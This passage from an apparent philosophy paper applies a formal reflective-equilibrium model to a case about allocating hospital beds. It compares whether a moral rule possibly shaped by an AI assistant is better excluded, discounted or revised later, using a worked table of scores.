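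Only two end states are serious candidates. In each, Ana accepts one of the two rules and everything it implies, so account and systematicity are both 1, and the two states differ only in faithfulness. To accept the life-years rule, she must give up her verdicts on cases 2 and 3, so *f* is 1.5. To accept the sickest-first rule, she must give up her verdict on case 1 and the life-years rule, so *f* is 1 + *w*.

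| Policy | Weight of the suspect rule | *Z* with life-years rule | *Z* with sickest-first rule | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full admission | 1 | 0.991 | 0.984 | Life-years |
| Mild discount | 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.988 | Life-years |
| Heavy discount | 0.3 | 0.991 | 0.993 | Sickest first |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0.991 | 0.996 | Sickest first |

The result changes when *w* is 0.5, because Ana's other verdicts favour the sickest-first rule by 1.5 to 1, and the suspect rule decides the outcome only if it counts for more than that difference of 0.5. The gaps in *Z* are small because faithfulness makes up only a tenth of the total, but the model picks the higher value however narrow the gap. The swap test's weights range from 0.43 to 0.73, on both sides of 0.5, so in this example the test would not be precise enough to determine which rule Ana should accept.

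If Ana had favoured the younger patient in case 3 as well, the life-years rule would have been best in every row, with an *f* of 1 compared with 1.5 + *w* for its rival. She would not have needed to decide what to do with the suspect judgment.

The example also shows how later revision can fail. Suppose Ana admits the rule at full weight, settles on the life-years state, and only then learns enough about her assistant to reduce the rule's weight to zero. The sickest-first state now scores higher, at 0.996 against 0.991, but each step of the model changes only the theory or only the commitments. Ana's commitments already match the life-years rule perfectly, so it is still the best theory for them, and no change to her commitments improves the score under that theory. Returning to her old verdict on case 2, for example, would gain 0.008 from faithfulness and lose 0.014 from account. She keeps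 the life-years rule after its original support has gone because she has adjusted her other commitments to fit it.

She can escape by dropping the suspect rule and starting again from her three original verdicts. The sickest-first rule is then the best theory at the first step, and she keeps it. A real person can change her principles and her verdicts together, so she doesn't have to get stuck as the model does. But someone who has spent months fitting her other views to a principle may well find that it still seems to explain them, and forget that she changed them to fit it.

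The model represents the debunking of a judgment poorly. Beisbart and colleagues suggest adding a background theory as a set of fixed claims that the person's theory and commitments must not contradict. Adding a theory of AI influence this way would change nothing, because it makes no claim about who should get a bed and so does not contradict the life-years rule. It can affect the result only by lowering the rule's weight. Revising a judgment later in this way therefore means lowering its weight later, while excluding it means setting its weight to zero at the start. The model also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights of the three standards, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose them. Scanlon's reply did not answer this part of Singer's complaint, although Ana can at least use the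 model to see what depends on her choice.

### When each policy is preferable

Exclusion is best when the evidence of distortion is strong, the judgment is general enough to steer the search for principles, and the person has plenty of other judgments on the subject. Ben should exclude the rule his hypnotist drew from a hat, since he has no reason to give it any weight. Exclusion is also safer for someone who knows she tends to build a theory quickly and then defend it. Ana should not exclude everything she has discussed with an assistant, because she would lose the corrections along with the distortions.

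Later revision suits a judgment that is only mildly suspect, or one that rests on an argument she can check. It requires other judgments, and at least one relevant background theory, that do not come from the same assistant. Without these, admitting the judgment and promising to revise it later is much the same as accepting it. She should also keep a record of what she thought at the start, so she can return to it if she has to start again.

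Discounting works best when someone has measured the influence and it affects many judgments slightly. A company that surveys thousands of people about hospital beds can apply an estimated discount to all heavy users of a particular assistant, even though the figure will be wrong for many of them. Ana can't tell whether an average fits her, and if she has no measurement, a weight of 0.6 is only a guess.

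Ana does not always have to choose. She can first work out which principles fit her judgments without the life-years rule, then put the rule back at full weight and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the suspicion makes no difference to her conclusion. If it changes, her conclusion depends on the suspect judgment, and she would do better to look for more cases she can judge independently than to argue about the exact discount. In the example, one more firm and independent verdict for the older patient would raise the sickest-first rule's lead from 0.5 to 1.5, so it would win even with the life-years rule at full weight.
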